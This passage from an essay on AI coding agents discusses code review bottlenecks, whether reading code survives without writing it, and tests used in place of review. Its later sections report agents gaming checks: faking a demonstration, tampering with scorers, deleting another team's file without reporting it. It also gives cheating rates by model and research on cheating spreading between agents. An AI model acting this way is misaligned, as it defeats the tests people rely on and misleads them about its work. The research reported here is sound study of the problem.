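The equal weights are only an illustration, but they show why a team that writes twice as much code might deliver only a fifth more software. Under this model, the way to deliver more is to increase human effort, make it more productive, or remove the need for it.

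The model fits the data, but nobody observed the reviewers. The largest drop, from 17.3 to 2.8, comes between lines of code and commits, before a reviewer normally sees the code. Some of the extra lines may just be the excess code that Karpathy complained about. Releases are also a crude measure, since a team can put more into each one. The study is strong evidence that writing more code doesn't deliver proportionally more software, but weaker evidence that review is the reason.

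Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps increased in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. The researchers could not tell whether the additional apps were poor or people had not found them yet.

### Two industry figures

Osmani used two sets of industry figures to argue that checking code had become the bottleneck. According to an unnamed survey in Osmani's essay, only 48% of developers consistently check AI-assisted code before committing it, and 38% find AI-written logic harder to review than human-written code. These figures match those in a survey by Sonar, which sells software that checks code automatically and so benefits if developers worry about unchecked code.

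The 48% figure may be accurate, but it is easy to misread. The other 52% may check most of their code. A developer who checks everything at work but skips a throwaway script at the weekend would be among them, and Karpathy advised watching closely only when the programmer cares about the code. The survey also relies on developers' accounts of their own habits, and "check" could mean anything from running the program to reading each line.

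Osmani's other figures come from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring the work of engineering teams. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, the average pull request was 154% larger, and review time rose by 91%. Osmani gives 91% as the upper end of a range in one place and as a single figure in another.

The increases in the number and size of pull requests together imply about five times as much changed code (1.98 × 2.54). If the 91% increase in review time is per pull request, reviewers spent about a quarter less time per line. But review time often includes the hours before anyone opens the pull request, so it may be a poor measure of how closely anyone read the code. He and colleagues, who had no such product to sell, found that the load per reviewer doubled, which is better evidence of the same pressure.

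More time would help reviewers less if they had to spend it on clutter. In October 2025, Willison (2025) quoted the programmer Simon Højberg, who complained that reviewers had become "the first layer of quality control instead of one of the last". He said they were pointing out unused functions and nonexistent libraries in code that its supposed authors had only skimmed.

### Whether reading survives without writing

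Karpathy didn't expect his reviewing to suffer as his ability to write code by hand faded, because he considered writing and reading code separate abilities (*Karpathy on Claude Code*). Writing code requires recalling many small details, mostly of syntax. A programmer who can no longer recall them can still understand them when reading, just as many people can read a foreign language they speak badly.

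Karpathy's experience suggests that programmers can still read code after a short break from writing it. But he had programmed for about two decades and had been delegating most of that work for only about two months, so his experience can't show what happens after several years, or to someone who never wrote much code.

In an exchange recorded in *Claude Code #4*, Rishika Gupta wrote that people who can't write a piece of code can't find the bugs in an AI's version of it. Someone replied that programmers can't even find the bugs in their own code. Another commenter described specifying test cases, having Claude add more and run them, and asking Codex for a second opinion.

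The newsletter's author, Zvi Mowshowitz, also disagreed with Gupta. He had used Claude Code to build a browser extension in a programming language he didn't know, and he could usually debug it because he understood its intended logic. He thought writing code, finding its bugs and directing an AI to find them were three different skills, and that finding a bug can be harder than writing the code.

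Gupta's claim is too strong. If the agent described in plain English how MenuGen identifies customers, anyone who knows that people often have two email addresses could object. But Mowshowitz's success doesn't settle the matter, because he was looking for the causes of problems he had noticed while using his extension. The repair shop's programmer has no symptom to start from when the export leaves out 850 jobs, and a user who can't read the code can only find the mistake by checking the file. Excess code is even harder for such a user to spot. Karpathy could ask "couldn't you just do this instead?" because he knew a shorter way to build the program.

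Reviewing code may be harder than writing it, even for people who can do both. The programmer who blogs as marvinh argues that someone who writes code knows the reason for each line, while a reviewer has to work out the reasons from the result. Silent assumptions are especially hard to review because there may have been no reason for them. For example, the agent may have exported fifty jobs just because those were at hand.

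Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports on a study in *Science* which found that less experienced programmers used AI most, but only experienced developers became more productive. The researchers analysed more than 30 million Python contributions from about 160,000 developers. Experienced developers may be better at spotting bad output, but they may also choose better tasks or write clearer requests. The data on AI use stop at the end of 2024, before coding agents were common.

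### The Shen and Tamkin trial

The best experiment on AI and programming skill is the Anthropic trial that Osmani cited in March. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned engineers to work with or without an AI assistant. Those who used AI did worse on a quiz about Trio, an unfamiliar Python library for programs that do several things at once. According to The Decoder, the assistant was based on GPT-4o, and the other group had only the documentation and web search.

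Engineer's Codex reports that the AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale. The gap is about 15 percentage points, slightly less than Osmani's figure, and about three quarters of a standard deviation. If AI made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance in only about one in a hundred such trials.

Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it generate the code scored below 40%. Shen and Tamkin did not randomly assign people to use it in these ways, so those who delegated the coding may have been less interested in Trio to begin with.

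The results are evidence against Karpathy's separation of reading and writing code, because the AI group did worse at both reading and debugging code. People who had not worked through the code themselves were less able to understand similar code afterwards.

But the participants were mostly junior engineers, and the trial measured how well they learned something new in a short session. It did not test whether experts lose a skill they already have. Goedecke's *How does AI impact skill formation?* questions many readers' assumption that the trial proved AI makes people "slower and dumber". The assistant was also an older-generation chatbot, and agents leave even less of the work to the user.

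The trial's results may still apply to experts working in an unfamiliar field. Karpathy valued agents partly because they let him work on code he had not known well enough to attempt. His decades of Python experience would help him, but the trial's participants also knew Python, and those who used AI still learned less about Trio. Experts who let an agent write their first program in a new field may therefore have to review it without the knowledge they would have gained by writing it.

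Writing some code by hand is an obvious remedy. Boykis (2026), an engineer who compares code generation to a slot machine, had "brain fog" after one agent session and followed a suggestion to rewrite parts of the code herself. This probably helps, but it takes time, and reviewers with twice as many pull requests have little to spare.

### Tests in place of reading

A test can check a program in seconds, so good success criteria could spare reviewers much of the reading. In the repair shop, the programmer could read a ten-line test instead of the export's 300 lines of code. Larger changes would spare the programmer more reading, and the programmer can run the same test after every later change without rereading anything.

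Someone still has to get the test right. Osmani warned that an agent will pursue wrong criteria as persistently as right ones, and he estimated that successful developers spend 70% of their time defining the problem and working out how to verify the solution. If a test wrongly expects the quoted price, it will approve every export that contains that price. So tests replace some of the reading with thinking about what the program should do, which requires knowledge of the business more than of syntax. This helps experienced people whose syntax is fading. Tests of behaviour also don't detect needless code or deleted comments.

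Tests also fail when an agent cheats on them. In what researchers call reward hacking, an agent passes a check without doing what the check was meant to ensure, as Codex did when it faked a demonstration for Luu. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries. For example, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

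| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

The margins of error are wide, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. Still, the choice of model clearly makes a large difference to how much a programmer can rely on tests. The improvement from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is what Cherny would expect. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

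For someone who merges 27 pull requests a day, a cheating rate of 0.8% would mean about one cheat every five days, 4.1% about one a day, and 62.8% about 17 a day. Rates in ordinary work are probably lower, because many everyday tasks offer no tempting shortcut. But even one cheat a week is a problem if nobody knows which of that week's 135 pull requests contains it.

Agents can cheat much more often when the instructions seem to allow it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Some may have taken this literally and treated passing the tests as the whole job. The condition closely resembles Karpathy's advice to give an agent tests to pass and "watch it go". Programmers could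 reduce the risk by explaining what the tests are for or hiding some of them from the agent.

Cheating is also hard to count outside such experiments. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable at detecting it, so the benchmark builds known loopholes into coding tasks and a program can record when an agent uses one. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects complaints from users. Of its 3,607 unverified reports of agents misbehaving, 217 concern reward hacking and 45 tampering with tests. Users can report only the cheats they notice, so these numbers don't show that cheating is rare.

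### Tests of automated reviewers

By the end of He and colleagues' study, automated reviewers examined more of the company's pull requests than people did, but He and colleagues write that such reviewers "are only beginning to be evaluated". The company's steady revert rate doesn't show how well they work, because it would look the same whether the automated reviewers caught many serious bugs or the agents introduced few.

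The independent experiments by Song and by Xiang and colleagues used short tasks and contest problems. The companies that sell automated reviews have not published how many bugs those reviews miss. Wu's account of the Claude Code team comes closest to a field test, but it is a company's description of its own product.

An independent test could add known errors to real pull requests and give the same changes to both automated reviewers and experienced people. The errors would need to include wrong assumptions and needless code as well as bugs that crash a program. The human results would matter as much as the automated ones, because the maintainers in METR's study approved only 68% of human-written changes that their own projects had already accepted. An automated reviewer could therefore make many mistakes and still be as consistent as a person.

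Catching an error may not be enough when several agents work together. In one of Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, compared with 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat. A team that lets agents read one another's rejected work may therefore have to remove cheats from the shared record as well as block them.

He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which pull requests can skip human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. The repair shop could let an automated reviewer approve a change to the colour of the export button. A person would still read any change that affects customers' phone numbers or the price they paid, and would have more than nine minutes for each because there would be fewer pull requests to review.
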